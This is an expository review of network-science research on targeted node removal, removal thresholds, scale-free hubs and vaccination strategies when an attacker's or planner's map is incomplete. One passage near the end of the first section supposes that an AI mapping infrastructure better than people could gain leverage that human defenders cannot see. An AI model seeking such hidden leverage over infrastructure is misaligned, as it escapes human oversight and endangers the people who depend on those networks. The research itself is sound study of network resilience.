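# Targeted attacks on networks when the attacker's map is incomplete

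## Hubs, removal thresholds and what an attacker may not know

In network science, a targeted attack is the removal of a network's nodes in order of importance, usually starting with the node that has the most links. The subject began to attract wide attention in 2000, when simulations showed that many networks stay largely connected after losing many nodes at random but break apart once a small share of their best-connected nodes is removed. The networks studied include the Internet, power grids, email traffic, the proteins of a cell and the contacts along which a disease spreads. For disease, the "attacker" is a vaccination campaign, because a person who can no longer pass on an infection is effectively removed from the network. Defenders use the same calculations to decide which nodes to protect.

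A network is a set of nodes joined in pairs by links, and the degree of a node is the number of links it has. A hub is a node whose degree is far above the network's average. Suppose a network has ten nodes, A to J, and ten links. Node A is linked to B, C, D, E, F and G, and the other four links join B to C, D to H, E to I and F to J. The average degree is 2, and A is a hub with degree 6, while every other node has degree 1 or 2. Removing a node also removes its links. If B, C, G, H, I or J is removed, the other nine nodes stay connected. Removing D, E or F cuts off one other node, and removing A leaves four separate pairs and G on its own. A random failure of one node has a one in ten chance of hitting A, but an attacker with the map can choose A first.

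The giant component of a large network is its largest connected piece, when that piece holds a sizeable share of all nodes. As the network loses nodes, the giant component shrinks slowly and then, past a certain point, breaks into fragments. The removal threshold, f_c, is the fraction of nodes that must be removed before it fragments, so a network with a high f_c is sturdy.

How much hubs matter depends on how unequal the degrees are. In a random network, where links fall between random pairs of nodes, degrees cluster around the average and hubs hardly occur. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with degree k falls roughly as k to the power minus gamma, where gamma is a constant, often between 2 and 3. With gamma at 2.5, nodes with 20 links are about one-sixth as common as nodes with 10, and the same ratio holds between nodes with 200 links and nodes with 100. Because each doubling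 of k reduces the share by the same factor, a few nodes can have very many links.

### The condition for a giant component

In a network wired at random, given its degrees, a giant component exists while the mean of k squared divided by the mean of k is at least 2, where k is a node's degree. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, gave a short argument for this rule, which the mathematicians Molloy and Reed had derived by another route in 1995. A random link is six times as likely to lead to a node with six links as to a node with one. The average degree of nodes reached this way is therefore higher than the plain average, and it equals the ratio. A walker arrives at each node by one link and needs a second to go further, so the ratio must be at least 2. *Network Robustness Revisited* (2022), a teaching review, explains the same condition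 in terms of exploration, where a walker who finds more than one new link, on average, at every node can continue until they have covered a sizeable share of the network.

In the ten-node example the mean of k is 2 and the mean of k squared is 6, so the ratio is 3. Removing G lowers it to about 2.7, and removing A lowers it to 1. Ten nodes are too few to do more than illustrate the rule, which can also fail in large networks if the links are not arranged at random. *Network Robustness Revisited* points out that one can build a network that averages a hundred new links per node reached but has no giant component.

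Hubs keep the ratio high because degrees are squared in its numerator. Node A has 6 of the 20 link ends in the example but contributes 36 of the 60 in the sum of squared degrees. In a larger network, one node of degree 100 adds as much to that sum as 2,500 nodes of degree 2.

The effect of random loss follows quickly. If a fraction f of nodes fails at random, each onward link still leads somewhere with probability 1 − f. The number of onward links per node reached was the ratio minus 1; it shrinks in proportion, and the giant component goes when it falls to 1. Hence

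f_c = 1 − 1/(ratio − 1).

A random network with an average of four links per node has a ratio of 5 and so an f_c of 0.75. For a map of 192,244 Internet routers, Barabási's textbook *Network Science* reports a ratio of 37.91, which gives an f_c of 0.972, so about 187,000 routers would have to fail together. In scale-free networks with gamma below 3, the ratio grows without limit as the network grows, because bigger networks have bigger hubs, and f_c approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues estimated that f_c for the Internet, with gamma near 2.5 and more than a million nodes, is above 99%. Random failure mostly removes nodes with few links, because most nodes have few, and the hubs keep the rest connected.

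### From random loss to targeted attack

The field began with *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000), which compared removing nodes at random with removing them from the highest degree down. It tested a random and a scale-free network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the scale-free network, removing a random 5% of the nodes left the average distance between nodes unchanged, while removing the top 5% by degree doubled it. Under attack, this network broke into small clusters once the fraction of nodes removed reached a threshold, f_c, of about 0.18. The threshold was lower in the two real networks, at about 0.03 for a map of 6,209 of the independently run networks that make up the Internet and 0.067 for a sample of the World Wide Web. On the Internet map, removing a random 2.5% of the nodes made no difference to distances, but removing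 the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled them.

They wrongly reported the same threshold, about 0.28, for the random network under random loss and under attack, which would mean that the order of removal doesn't matter in a network without hubs. The formula above gives 0.75 for random loss in that network. *Nature* published an *Erratum* to the paper in January 2001, and Albert and Barabási's later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, also describes random networks as breaking sooner under attack. Both kinds of network therefore break sooner under attack than under random loss, but the difference is larger for scale-free networks, which outlast random ones when losses are random and break sooner when the hubs are removed first.

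*Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (Cohen et al., 2001) sets out the theory of attack. Removing the best-connected fraction f of the nodes lowers the highest degree left in the network, which directly reduces the ratio. It also removes the survivors' links to those hubs, which has exactly the same effect as random loss. The share of links that lead to removed nodes is f^((gamma − 2)/(gamma − 1)). When gamma is 2.5, this is the cube root of f, so the top 1% of nodes account for about 22% of all link ends. With the same gamma and a smallest degree of 1, the paper's equation gives an f_c of about 0.056. By then the attacker has removed 38% of the link ends, and no remaining node began with more than about seven links. Under random loss, a large network of the same kind has an f_c close to 1.

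They found a finite threshold for every gamma above 2, and it is higher when the smallest degree is larger. Damage starts before the threshold. As removals approach it, the average distance between nodes goes from growing with the logarithm of the component's size to growing with its square root, so whatever travels over the network has much further to go.

*Network Science* sets the two thresholds side by side for ten real networks, seven of which appear here.

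| Network | f_c, random loss | f_c, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Protein interactions | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| World Wide Web | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Internet (routers) | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Power grid | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Film actors | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Scientific citations | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The thresholds in the last column vary widely. The power grid is not scale-free, yet it breaks at 0.20, while the actor and citation networks have much higher thresholds because they have so many links per node. *Scale-free networks resistant to intentional attacks* (Gallos and Argyrakis, 2007) describes a large class of networks that earlier work had labelled scale-free but that stay robust when their most connected nodes are removed. The Internet's threshold is about five times higher on a map of routers (0.16) than on the map Albert and colleagues used (0.03), whose nodes are whole networks.

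Attackers can also rank nodes in different ways. *Attack vulnerability of complex networks* (Holme, Kim and colleagues, 2002) tested four removal orders on two real networks and four models. It ranked nodes by degree or by betweenness, which measures how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through a node, and either fixed the ranking at the start or recalculated it after every removal. Recalculating usually did more harm, because removing a hub changes which of the remaining nodes matter most. On the standard scale-free model, recalculated betweenness was the most damaging, followed by recalculated degree and then the two fixed rankings, although the four hardly differed early in the attack. In a "small-world" model, however, where nearly all nodes have similar degrees, recalculated degree was for a while the least harmful of the four.

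### What the attacker has to know

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can see every node and link and, in the recalculated versions, can see them afresh after each removal. *Network Science* notes that the procedure "assumes a detailed knowledge of the network topology". The assumption is plainly unrealistic for vaccination, as Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham objected in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, which proposes a method that does not need such knowledge. Even in the founding experiment, Albert and colleagues worked with only 325,729 of the more than 800 million documents they took the Web to contain, because nobody had a full map. Defenders may also lack a full map. Liu, Sanhedrai and colleagues (2020) note in *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge* that people in control of a network often know only a small part of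 its structure.

Knowledge can fall short in several ways, and the ten-node network shows how differently they work.

- The ranking may be blurred, so that the attacker hits high-degree nodes more often but not reliably. Gallos, Cohen and colleagues (2005), in *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies*, model this by making the chance of picking a node proportional to its degree raised to a power, the targeting exponent a. At a = 0 the choice is random and A is the first pick one time in ten. At a = 1 it is three times in ten, at a = 2 six in ten, and at very large values A is a certainty.
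- The attacker may see only a small sample. Someone who can check the degrees of three nodes drawn at random, and removes the best of them, finds A three times in ten.
- In a local attack the attacker sees only the neighbours of nodes already taken and chooses among them. Starting from H, they see D and nothing else. From D they see A.
- The map may have errors in its links. A missing link is a real link absent from the map, and a false link is one that the map shows and the network lacks. If the map omits three of A's six links, A still ranks first. If it omits A's links to D, E, F and G, A ties with B and C. Six false links attached to G would put G, a node of no importance, at the top.
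- A hub may be hidden, which means that it is missing from the attacker's map but still connected in the real network. Without A the map shows four pairs and a loner, and nothing on it suggests that one node ties them together.

Someone with a small sample or a local view of a network knows that they can't see most of it. But a map with missing links or a hidden hub can look complete, so an attacker may confidently attack the wrong node, and a defender using the same map may confidently protect the wrong one.

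The original papers use some symbols differently. From here on, f_c always means the fraction of nodes removed at the threshold. Gallos and colleagues call this fraction p_c, so a low p_c means an effective attack. Liu and colleagues use p_c for the fraction left, so a high p_c means an effective attack, and their p_c of 0.7 is an f_c of 0.3. Cohen and colleagues' 2000 and 2001 papers use alpha for the exponent called gamma here, while Gallos and colleagues use alpha for the targeting exponent a.

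Researchers disagree about how much an incomplete map weakens a targeted attack. Some hold that a little knowledge is enough, because even a weak preference for hubs lowers the removal threshold f_c most of the way to its value under a fully informed attack. Others hold that hiding a few nodes protects a network if they are the right ones. A third group argues that a map of connections is the wrong knowledge, because the damage to a power grid or supply chain depends on the loads it carries and where they shift after a failure. The answer affects whether an AI that mapped infrastructure and organizations better than people do would gain leverage that human defenders cannot see. If a little knowledge is enough, a better map would add little to what ordinary attackers already have. If hiding hubs protects a network, an AI that could find them would gain a great deal. If loads decide the outcome,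 the advantage would go to whoever models them best.

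## The view that a little knowledge is enough

An attacker with an incomplete map falls between random removal and a fully informed attack. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, states the usual expectation that immunization works better the more of the network its planners know. This holds in several models, but a little knowledge brings most of the gain. Most of this work concerns vaccination, though the same thresholds apply to attacks. *Efficient local strategies for vaccination and network attack* (Holme, 2004) argues that large attacks probably rely on local information, so a serious case to prepare for is an attacker who uses the most efficient vaccination strategy.

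### A weak preference for hubs

In the model by Gallos and colleagues of an attacker with a blurred ranking, each strike picks a node with probability proportional to k^a. The damage depends on w, the share of strikes that land on the best-connected nodes. For the top fraction x of the nodes in a large scale-free network,

w = x^(1 − a/(gamma − 1)),

provided that a is below gamma − 1. When gamma is 2.5 and a is 1, the power is 1/3. The cube root of 0.01 is about 0.22, so roughly one strike in five lands on the top 1% of nodes. Under random removal (a = 0) it is one in a hundred.

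The formula stops working at a = gamma − 1 because the largest hubs then begin to dominate the attack. Below that value, their share of the strikes shrinks as the network grows, because there are so many smaller nodes. Above it, they receive nearly every strike however large the network is, and Gallos and colleagues treat the attack as equivalent to one with full knowledge. At the boundary, w is the logarithm of the number of top nodes divided by the logarithm of the number of all nodes, which is two-thirds for the top 10,000 nodes in a million. If gamma is 2.5, the boundary is a = 1.5, where an attacker is about 32 times as likely to strike a node with 100 links as one with 10.

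To find the threshold f_c, they simulated networks of a million nodes and removed nodes one at a time with these probabilities until the condition for a giant component no longer held. With gamma at 2.5, f_c drops from 1 under random removal to about 0.25 when one strike in five hits the top 1% of nodes by degree, and to about 0.07 when the attacker knows all the hubs. Once a passes gamma − 1, f_c levels off, so further knowledge doesn't help the attacker. For gamma below 3, f_c is below 1 even when a is only slightly above zero.

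The paper's printed formula for the threshold, f_c, needs a correction. It adds up, over all degrees, the chance that a node has escaped every strike, and equates the sum with the fraction of nodes removed. But the sum is the fraction of nodes left, so f_c is 1 minus the sum. With gamma = 2.5, a = 1 and a smallest degree of 1, the sum is 0.75, so f_c is 0.25, which matches the value in the paper's text.

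The same calculation shows that such a weak preference does so much damage because its effect accumulates over many strikes, and fastest against the nodes with the most links. At the threshold, a node with one link has an 88% chance of having escaped, a node with ten links has a 27% chance, and a node with 22 links, roughly the cutoff for the top 1%, has a 6% chance. Although four strikes in five miss the top 1% at the outset, about 98% of that group has gone by the time the network breaks up.

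Gallos and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows only a small fraction of the hubs can damage the Internet efficiently. Their model doesn't support a claim that broad, because no hub in it is out of reach and the attacker eventually hits almost all of them. An attacker who knew a fixed fifth of the hubs and could never find the others would leave four-fifths of them standing, which is enough to hold together the rest of a large network with gamma below 3. The attack also takes about three and a half times as many strikes as a fully informed one, since it must remove 25% of the nodes rather than 7%.

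The exponent a can reflect both what the attacker knows and how hard each node is to disable. The paper gives the example of a university network whose main routers, with hundreds of links, are out of service about a tenth as often as end users' machines, which corresponds to an a of about −1/2. The authors suggest that the people with the most links in criminal organisations are often the least known, which also lowers a. Hardened or obscure hubs can offset some of the advantage an attacker gains from knowing the network. They cannot make a large network with gamma below 3 any safer than it is under random loss, because its f_c under random loss is already 1.

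For every positive value of a tested, distances at the threshold grew in the same way as under a fully informed attack. A less informed attacker needs more removals to reach the threshold, but the remaining network is stretched out in the same way.

### The best of a few random nodes

In Liu and colleagues' model, the attacker sees the degrees of n nodes at each step, drawn at random from those still standing, and removes the one with the highest degree. With n = 1 this is random removal, and when n covers the whole network it is a fully informed attack. The degrees are not updated as neighbours are removed, since people in an interview are unlikely to know that a contact has just had a vaccine.

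The effect on the network follows from a short calculation. Let F(k) be the share of nodes that have degree k or less at the start, let p be the fraction of nodes still standing, and let F_p(k) be the share of those standing nodes with degree k or less. The removed node has degree k or less only if all n nodes in the sample do, and the probability of that is F_p(k)^n. Each removal therefore lowers the number of standing nodes with degree k or less by F_p(k)^n on average. Written as an equation for the share itself, this gives

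p · dF_p/dp = F_p^n − F_p.

The quantity F_p^(1−n) − 1 turns out to shrink in exact proportion to p^(n−1). It equals F(k)^(1−n) − 1 at the start, when p is 1, so

F_p(k) = (1 + (F(k)^(1−n) − 1) · p^(n−1))^(−1/(n−1)).

Suppose n is 10 and the attacker has removed a tenth of all nodes, so that p is 0.9. For the nodes below the top 1%, F is 0.99. Then 0.99^(−9) − 1 is 0.095, 0.9^9 is 0.387, and their product is 0.037, which gives an F_p of 0.996. The original top 1% now makes up 0.4% of the remaining nodes, or 0.36% of the original network, so the attacker has removed about 64% of it, compared with 10% under random removal.

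The table repeats this calculation for other values of n. The last column gives f_c for a random network with an average of four links per node, calculated from the formula and the condition for a giant component.

| Nodes seen at each step (n) | Share of the top 1% gone when a tenth of all nodes has gone | f_c, random network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 64% | 0.39 |
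| All | 100% | 0.36 |

Seeing one extra node lowers f_c by 0.16, and seeing ten closes more than nine-tenths of the gap between no knowledge and full knowledge. *Generalized k-cores of networks under attack with limited knowledge* (2021) reports a similar pattern, with the largest change from n = 1 to n = 2, for a stricter measure of survival, the core that remains after repeatedly pruning poorly connected nodes together with their neighbours.

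Samples of ten work so well in a random network because even a fully informed attacker has to remove the top 36% of its nodes. At the start, a sample of ten misses that group only about 1% of the time, so nearly every strike hits a node the informed attacker would also remove. Liu and colleagues show that the remaining gap in f_c shrinks roughly as e^(−cn)/n, where n is the sample size and c is a constant that depends on the network, so increasing n beyond ten or so makes almost no difference.

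An attacker needs larger samples to break up a scale-free network, because a few very large hubs can hold it together. When the sample size n is small, a very large hub is almost certain to be the most connected node in any sample that includes it, so the attacker removes it. Each sample is about n times as likely to include the hub as a single random draw, so the hub's chance of surviving until a fraction p of the nodes is left is p^n, compared with p under random removal. With a degree exponent gamma of 2.5, a network of N nodes breaks up when p^n falls to about N^(−1/4), ignoring a constant factor. Larger networks have larger hubs, so the attacker has to remove a larger share of them.

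Solving for p, the fraction of nodes left at the threshold, gives exp(−ln N/(4n)). If n is much smaller than ln N, p is close to zero and the attacker has to remove nearly every node. If n grows in proportion to ln N, p approaches a fixed value however large the network becomes. For a million nodes with a smallest degree of 2, the full approximation gives an f_c of about 0.98 at n = 1 and about 0.55 at n = 5, while a fully informed attacker needs about 0.2. The n required grows slowly with network size, because ln N is about 14 for a million nodes and only about 23 for eight billion.

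They also tested six real networks, including two maps of the networks that make up the Internet, the friendships on a social site and a file-sharing system. In 200 simulations of each, the thresholds broadly matched the theory, and samples of about ten worked well. For the Covid-19 pandemic, they suggested that supermarket testers could ask a few people entering together about their contacts, then test or quarantine only the best connected.

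The attacker knows only a few degrees at a time but looks up many in total. To reach an f_c of 0.39 with n = 10, the attacker makes 3.9 times as many degree lookups as there are nodes in the network, and anyone who kept the answers would soon have ranked almost every node. The result shows that forgetting earlier lookups only slightly weakens the attack and that separate teams need not pool what they learn. It does not show that a network is vulnerable to someone who can inspect only a small part of it. It also assumes that the attacker can inspect every node and that the reported degrees are accurate.

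### Asking for a neighbour

In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed acquaintance immunization, which works even when nobody knows the degrees. A campaign picks people at random, asks each to name a random contact, and vaccinates the contact.

The method relies on the bias behind the condition for a giant component, which is that random links tend to lead to hubs. Suppose that a network has N nodes and that a share P(k) of them have degree k. Together those nodes own N · k · P(k) link ends, out of a total of N times the mean degree. A link followed at random therefore leads to a node of degree k with probability

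k · P(k) / mean k.

In the ten-node network described earlier, a random link end belongs to hub A with probability 0.3, although A is only one node in ten. The best-known consequence is that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, trace this result to the sociologist Scott Feld, who showed it in 1991.

Asking a random person to name a random contact differs slightly from following a random link. Lee and Jo explain that the average degree found by following links depends only on how many nodes have each degree, while the average found by asking people also depends on who is linked to whom. In the ten-node network, asking finds A with probability 0.35, because most of A's neighbours have only one other contact to name. Where hubs link mainly to other hubs, asking finds them less often than following links does,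 although the average degree of the people named never falls below the network's average.

For scale-free networks with gamma between 2 and 3, acquaintance immunization lowers f_c from 1 to about 0.25. Gallos and colleagues' attacker reaches the same value with a at 1. The values match because a hub with 100 contacts has 100 people who might name it, so the vaccination campaign picks nodes roughly in proportion to their degree without knowing any degrees. The attacker in the first model needed some knowledge of degrees to do this. Vaccinating only people whom at least two others have named lowers f_c further. The method also helped in populations that weren't scale-free, such as one with a small, moderately better-connected group.

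Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham calculate that, for gamma = 2.5, an immunization campaign that asks people to name a contact has to query 81% of the population, or about 40% if each person names more than one. They end by remarking that concentrating on people named by another member is an efficient way to break up a terrorist network.

Acquaintance immunization can work nearly as well as full knowledge if people are asked to name a well-connected contact. In *Improving immunization strategies*, Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues (2007) asked each randomly chosen person for a contact who had more than a set number of contacts. They tested this on a scale-free model and on networks of roughly 10,000 people each, built from records of messages, guestbook entries, flirtations and friendships in an online community. With a cut-off of seven contacts, f_c fell from about 0.26 for ordinary acquaintance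 immunization to about 0.06, which is comparable to vaccinating the best-connected people from a complete list. With a cut-off of four, it was still below 0.10. Asking for "a friend who is better connected than you" gave a result in between, and people can answer that question without counting.

More local knowledge did not always help. If everyone named their best-connected contact, almost all pointed to the same few hubs, and the campaign could run out of new people to vaccinate before the network broke up. Setting the cut-off too high failed for a similar reason, because too few people met it.

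Holme compared four vaccination strategies on three real networks and three models: random vaccination, acquaintance immunization, vaccinating a random person's best-connected neighbour, and vaccinating the neighbour with the most links outside the random person's circle. The three neighbour strategies also had "chained" versions, which started each step from the person last vaccinated. Choosing the best-connected neighbour or the one with the most outside links worked best on every network except a small-world model, and both did much better than random vaccination even on a model in which very large hubs hardly occur. On the largest real network, of 58,342 scientists linked by joint papers, choosing the neighbour with the most outside links was more than twice as efficient as any other strategy when the campaign covered about 25% to 40% of people.

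The chained versions had mixed results. On the small-world model they did worse than random vaccination, and Holme suggests that in networks with many closed triangles a chain may get stuck in one neighbourhood. The paper is inconsistent about where chains do better. Its results favour them on two of the models, but Holme writes in the summary that they do better on real networks and worse on models. More relevant here, if people know little about their contacts, both of the better strategies turn into acquaintance immunization, so they do no worse than it does.

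Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Acquaintance immunization with limited knowledge of network structure*, compared the degrees of n acquaintances and immunized the best connected of them. This worked better than acquaintance immunization alone and better than immunizing the best connected of n random people.

All of these methods depend on the network having hubs. In a road network, almost every junction has a similar number of roads, and *Interventions with Inversity in Unknown Networks Can Help Regulate Contagion* (2021) found that only 37% of nodes had neighbours with a higher average degree than their own. Asking a neighbour gains little in such a network, but hubs also do little to hold it together.

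Rosenblatt, Smith and colleagues (2020) ran a harsher test in *Immunization strategies in networks with missing data*, hiding some people from the planners altogether. They built networks of 1,000 people that resembled the contacts of people at high risk of HIV in Colorado Springs. They hid up to 80% of the people at random, chose whom to immunize from the rest, and simulated outbreaks on the full network. Without immunization, an average of 58% of people caught the infection. Every targeted method beat random immunization, even with 80% of people hidden.

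When planners immunized the 15% of people with the most known contacts, the average outbreak still grew from 11% of the population with a complete list to 42% with 80% of the list missing. Somewhere between 40% and 80% missing, acquaintance immunization began to outperform the methods that rank everyone on the list. The version that held up best added each newly named contact to the list, so the campaign found the hubs it had missed at the start. A little knowledge was thus always better than none, but it came close to full knowledge only when planners could fill in the list by asking people about their contacts.

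### When protection fades

More knowledge can help less than the thresholds above suggest, because removed nodes can return when vaccines wear off or engineers repair routers. Suppose a campaign protects every node, and a random share r of them then lose their protection. The network is now in the same state as after the random loss of a fraction 1 − r of its nodes. The router map mentioned earlier has an f_c of 0.972 under random loss, so it keeps a giant component whenever r is above 2.8%, although a small one if r is only just above. No choice of targets does better than protecting every node, so with a 3% lapse rate a giant component would remain whether or not the planner had the full map.

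The effect is milder in networks without large hubs. In the random network with four links per node, a giant component survives every possible campaign only if more than 25% of the protection lapses. If 10% lapses, f_c rises from 0.75 to 0.83 for random choice, from 0.39 to 0.48 for the best of ten nodes, and from 0.36 to 0.47 for full knowledge. Knowing more still helps almost as much as it does when no protection lapses. The objection is therefore strongest for scale-free networks, where a few returning hubs can reconnect the rest.

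It also assumes that nobody returns after the first round. A campaign that keeps asking for contacts will find a lapsed hub as easily as it did the first time, and an attacker who keeps sampling has the same advantage. Repair is a harder problem for the attacker than random lapses, because repair crews would probably restore the hubs first.

### Attacks that spread from node to node

An attacker who has to move through a network cannot pick nodes at random. Xiao and Xiao (2006), in *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks*, simulated local attacks in which the attacker can also see the degrees of the neighbours within reach. They used a standard scale-free model with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, and an Internet model with 6,470 nodes and 12,560 links. An attacker with full knowledge, who removed the best-connected remaining node each time, broke up the scale-free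 model at an f_c of about 0.14 and the Internet model at about 0.027.

The simplest local attack followed a single path, always moving to the best-connected neighbour of the node it had just taken. It did poorly because it often reached a node with no hub beside it and then had to remove nodes with few links. A coordinated version, which chose the best-connected neighbour of any node taken so far, reached almost the same threshold as an attack with full knowledge. But it needs constant communication between all parts of the attack, so Xiao and Xiao also tried a parallel version that needs none. At each step, it took every neighbour whose degree was above a fixed bound.

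| Attack | f_c, Internet model | f_c, scale-free model |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 0.027 | 0.14 |
| Parallel local attack, bound of 10 | 0.029 | stopped early |
| Parallel local attack, bound of 4 | 0.048 | 0.16 |

With a bound of 10, the local attack on the Internet model had to remove only 0.2 percentage points more of the nodes than an attack with full knowledge. On the scale-free model, the same bound ended the attack after 17 steps, with the network still largely connected, because no node within reach had enough links to qualify. A bound that is too low wastes removals and gives defenders more time to react. Choosing a bound that suits the network therefore requires some knowledge of the whole.

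Xiao and Xiao attribute the success of local attacks to the links between hubs. In most complex networks the high-degree nodes form a connected group, so an attacker who reaches one of them can move from hub to hub with hardly any detours through minor nodes. A first hub is also easy to reach. The largest one in the Internet model has 1,458 links, which puts more than a fifth of all nodes one step away from it.

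Their evidence comes from two networks of modest size, and their attackers always see their neighbours' true degrees. In the simulations, the damage from a parallel attack builds slowly at first and then accelerates, so early detection is valuable to defenders. The attackers could reach the largest hubs in all of these local attacks, as the samplers and the vaccinators could. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Xiao found that an attacker whose map lacked only the largest hub did far worse than one with a complete map.

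## The view that hiding a few nodes protects a network

Gallos and colleagues model an attacker who can eventually hit any hub, whereas the argument for hiding nodes is about an attacker who never hits certain nodes because they are missing from the map.

### Missing one hub

Xiao and Xiao tested this on the same two networks as their local attacks. The attacker removed nodes from the highest degree down but overlooked the largest hub. On the Internet model of 6,470 nodes, f_c rose from 2.7% to 30%, or from about 175 nodes to about 1,940. On the scale-free model of 10,000 nodes, it rose from 14% to 21%. In *Tolerance of Intentional Attacks in Complex Communication Networks*, Xiao, Xiao and Cheng later revised the 30% to 28.7% and the 21% to 20%. They treated a network as broken once its largest piece held no more than 5% of the original nodes.

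The effect is larger on the Internet model because its largest hub has 1,458 links, compared with 386 in the scale-free model. A surviving hub and its surviving neighbours always form one connected piece. On the Internet model, the limit of 5% of the nodes is 323, so an attacker who leaves the hub in place has to remove at least 1,136 of its neighbours, or 17.6% of all nodes, to bring that piece within the limit. In the scale-free model, the hub and all its neighbours total 387 nodes, already below the limit of 500.

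When the attacker missed the hub, the average distance between connected nodes also stayed fairly short until the network broke up. But the hub then becomes a single point of failure. If an attacker who has removed the other top nodes discovers the hub, removing it as well achieves nearly the same result as a fully informed attack.

Xiao and Xiao also tested an attacker who removed all the biggest hubs (the top 1% of nodes) but missed either 10% or 50% of the medium-sized nodes (the next 3%). Both gaps made the attack less efficient. On the scale-free model, missing half of the medium-sized nodes raised f_c to 26%, more than missing the largest hub did. The 150 missed nodes had 12 to 23 links each, for a total of at least 1,800 link ends, over four times as many as the hub. On the Internet model, missing 97 medium-sized nodes mattered less than missing the hub. Xiao and colleagues suggest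 that defenders may sometimes do better to hide medium-sized nodes, because the big hubs are obvious.

These experiments cover one map of the Internet from January 2000 and one model network. They also make the unusual assumption that the attacker's map is perfect except for the information deliberately hidden.

### Hiding nodes at random

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *A Robustness Model of Complex Networks with Tunable Attack Information Parameter*, studied gaps in the attacker's knowledge more generally, using a parameter that ranges from random failure to a fully informed attack. They found that hiding a small fraction of nodes at random can keep a scale-free network from collapsing, but an attacker who detects a small fraction of nodes can destroy it if the detection favours hubs.

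The result for random hiding follows from the argument about lapsed protection in the previous section. Suppose that a random share h of the nodes is missing from the map. Even if the attacker removes every node on it, the network is in the same state as after the random loss of a fraction 1 − h, so a giant component survives if

h > 1/(ratio − 1),

where the ratio is again the mean of k squared divided by the mean of k. It makes no difference how well the attacker ranks the visible nodes.

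Cohen and colleagues give an approximation for the ratio that treats degrees as continuous. When gamma is 2.5, it reduces to the square root of the product of the smallest and largest degrees. For a network of a million nodes with degrees from 2 to 1,000, that is 44.7, so h has to be above 1/43.7, or about 2.3%. Restricting degrees to whole numbers raises the required share slightly, to 2.6%. The attacker could therefore map and remove 97% of the nodes and still leave a giant component.

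The very large hubs keep the share of nodes that must be hidden small. That share is 25% in the random network with four links per node, and *Network robustness and fragility* gives 17% for a network with gamma at 2.5 in which nodes with many more than 100 links are rare. Smaller networks also need a larger hidden share. A network with about 11,000 nodes, gamma at 2.5 and a smallest degree of 2 would have only about one node with 1,000 links, and a random 2.3% of the nodes would usually not include it. The largest hub in such a sample would typically have about 80 links. Repeating the calculation with the hubs in a typical sample gives a required share of about 6%.

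The finding about detection follows from the theory of targeted attack. In the million-node example, a fully informed attacker breaks up the network by removing the best-connected 14% of the nodes, or about 20% in the continuous approximation. An attacker whose map shows only those nodes can do the same, even though the map leaves out more than four-fifths of the network. Hiding a few nodes therefore protects the network only if some of them are hubs. A random sample includes hubs in proportion to their number, but a real attacker may well detect hubs more easily than other nodes.

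### How much of the network survives

A giant component can be very small. Cohen, ben-Avraham and Havlin, in *Percolation Critical Exponents in Scale-Free Networks*, give equations for its size. Let u be the probability that a random link does not lead to the giant component. Either the node at its end has gone, with probability 1 − h, or the node is still there but none of its other k − 1 links leads to the giant component. This gives

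u = 1 − h + h · (sum over k of k · P(k) · u^(k−1)) / mean k,

where P(k) is the share of nodes with degree k. The giant component then holds a share h · (1 − sum over k of P(k) · u^k) of all the original nodes.

The table applies this method to the million-node example. The middle column is for an attacker who removes only the visible nodes with six or more links, which would break up the network if nothing were hidden. The last column is for an attacker who removes every visible node.

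| Nodes hidden at random | Share of all nodes still connected, visible nodes with six or more links removed | Share of all nodes still connected, every visible node removed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 33% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 43% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 60% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 71% | 14% |

If 6% of the nodes are hidden and an attacker removes all the others, 60,000 nodes remain, but only about 2,400 of them are connected to one another. By the 5% standard that Xiao and colleagues use, the defender would have to hide about 19% of the nodes to prevent collapse. A network can therefore count as "not collapsed" in the theory even if it no longer works.

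The giant component shrinks quickly as the hidden share of nodes, h, falls. For a scale-free network with gamma at 2.5 and no limit on hub size, Cohen, ben-Avraham and Havlin's equations imply that the fraction of hidden nodes in the giant component grows as the square of h. Cirigliano, Timár and Castellano (2024), in *Scaling and universality for percolation in random networks*, note that the exponent is one higher if the size is measured against all the original nodes. Hiding half as many nodes therefore leaves a giant component about one-eighth the size.

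The defender does much better in the middle column, where hiding only 6% of nodes keeps a third of the network connected after an attack that would otherwise have broken it up. The attacker has no reason to remove nodes with few links, and the hidden hubs keep these nodes connected. To reduce the network to the sizes in the last column, the attacker has to remove 70% to 94% of all nodes one by one. The case for concealment is therefore strongest when the attacker can remove only a moderate number of nodes.

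### Striking nodes whose links are unknown

An attacker who knows that some nodes exist, but not how many links they have (their degrees), can still attack them at random. Li, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal Attack Strategy in Random Scale-Free Networks Based on Incomplete Information*, divided a network into a region where the attacker knows the degrees and a region where they are unknown, and looked for the best way to split a fixed number of strikes between the two. They found that a small attack should go mostly to the known region and a larger one mostly to the unknown region.

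A network wired at random loses its giant component when the sum of k · (k − 1) over the surviving nodes falls below the sum of k over all the original nodes, where k is a node's original number of links. Removing a node lowers the first sum by that node's k · (k − 1). In the million-node example, k · (k − 1) averages about 174 over all nodes because a few hubs contribute so much, and a visible node with 14 links contributes about the same. The attacker should therefore begin with the visible nodes that have more than about 14 links, roughly 4% of those on the map. After that, a blind strike does more damage on average than a strike on the best remaining visible node, because it may hit a large hub.

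Once the attacker has struck every node in the unknown region, the only targets left are visible nodes with fewer links. This fits another result by Li and colleagues, who found that as the attack grows, the best division of strikes shifts in one direction and then reverses.

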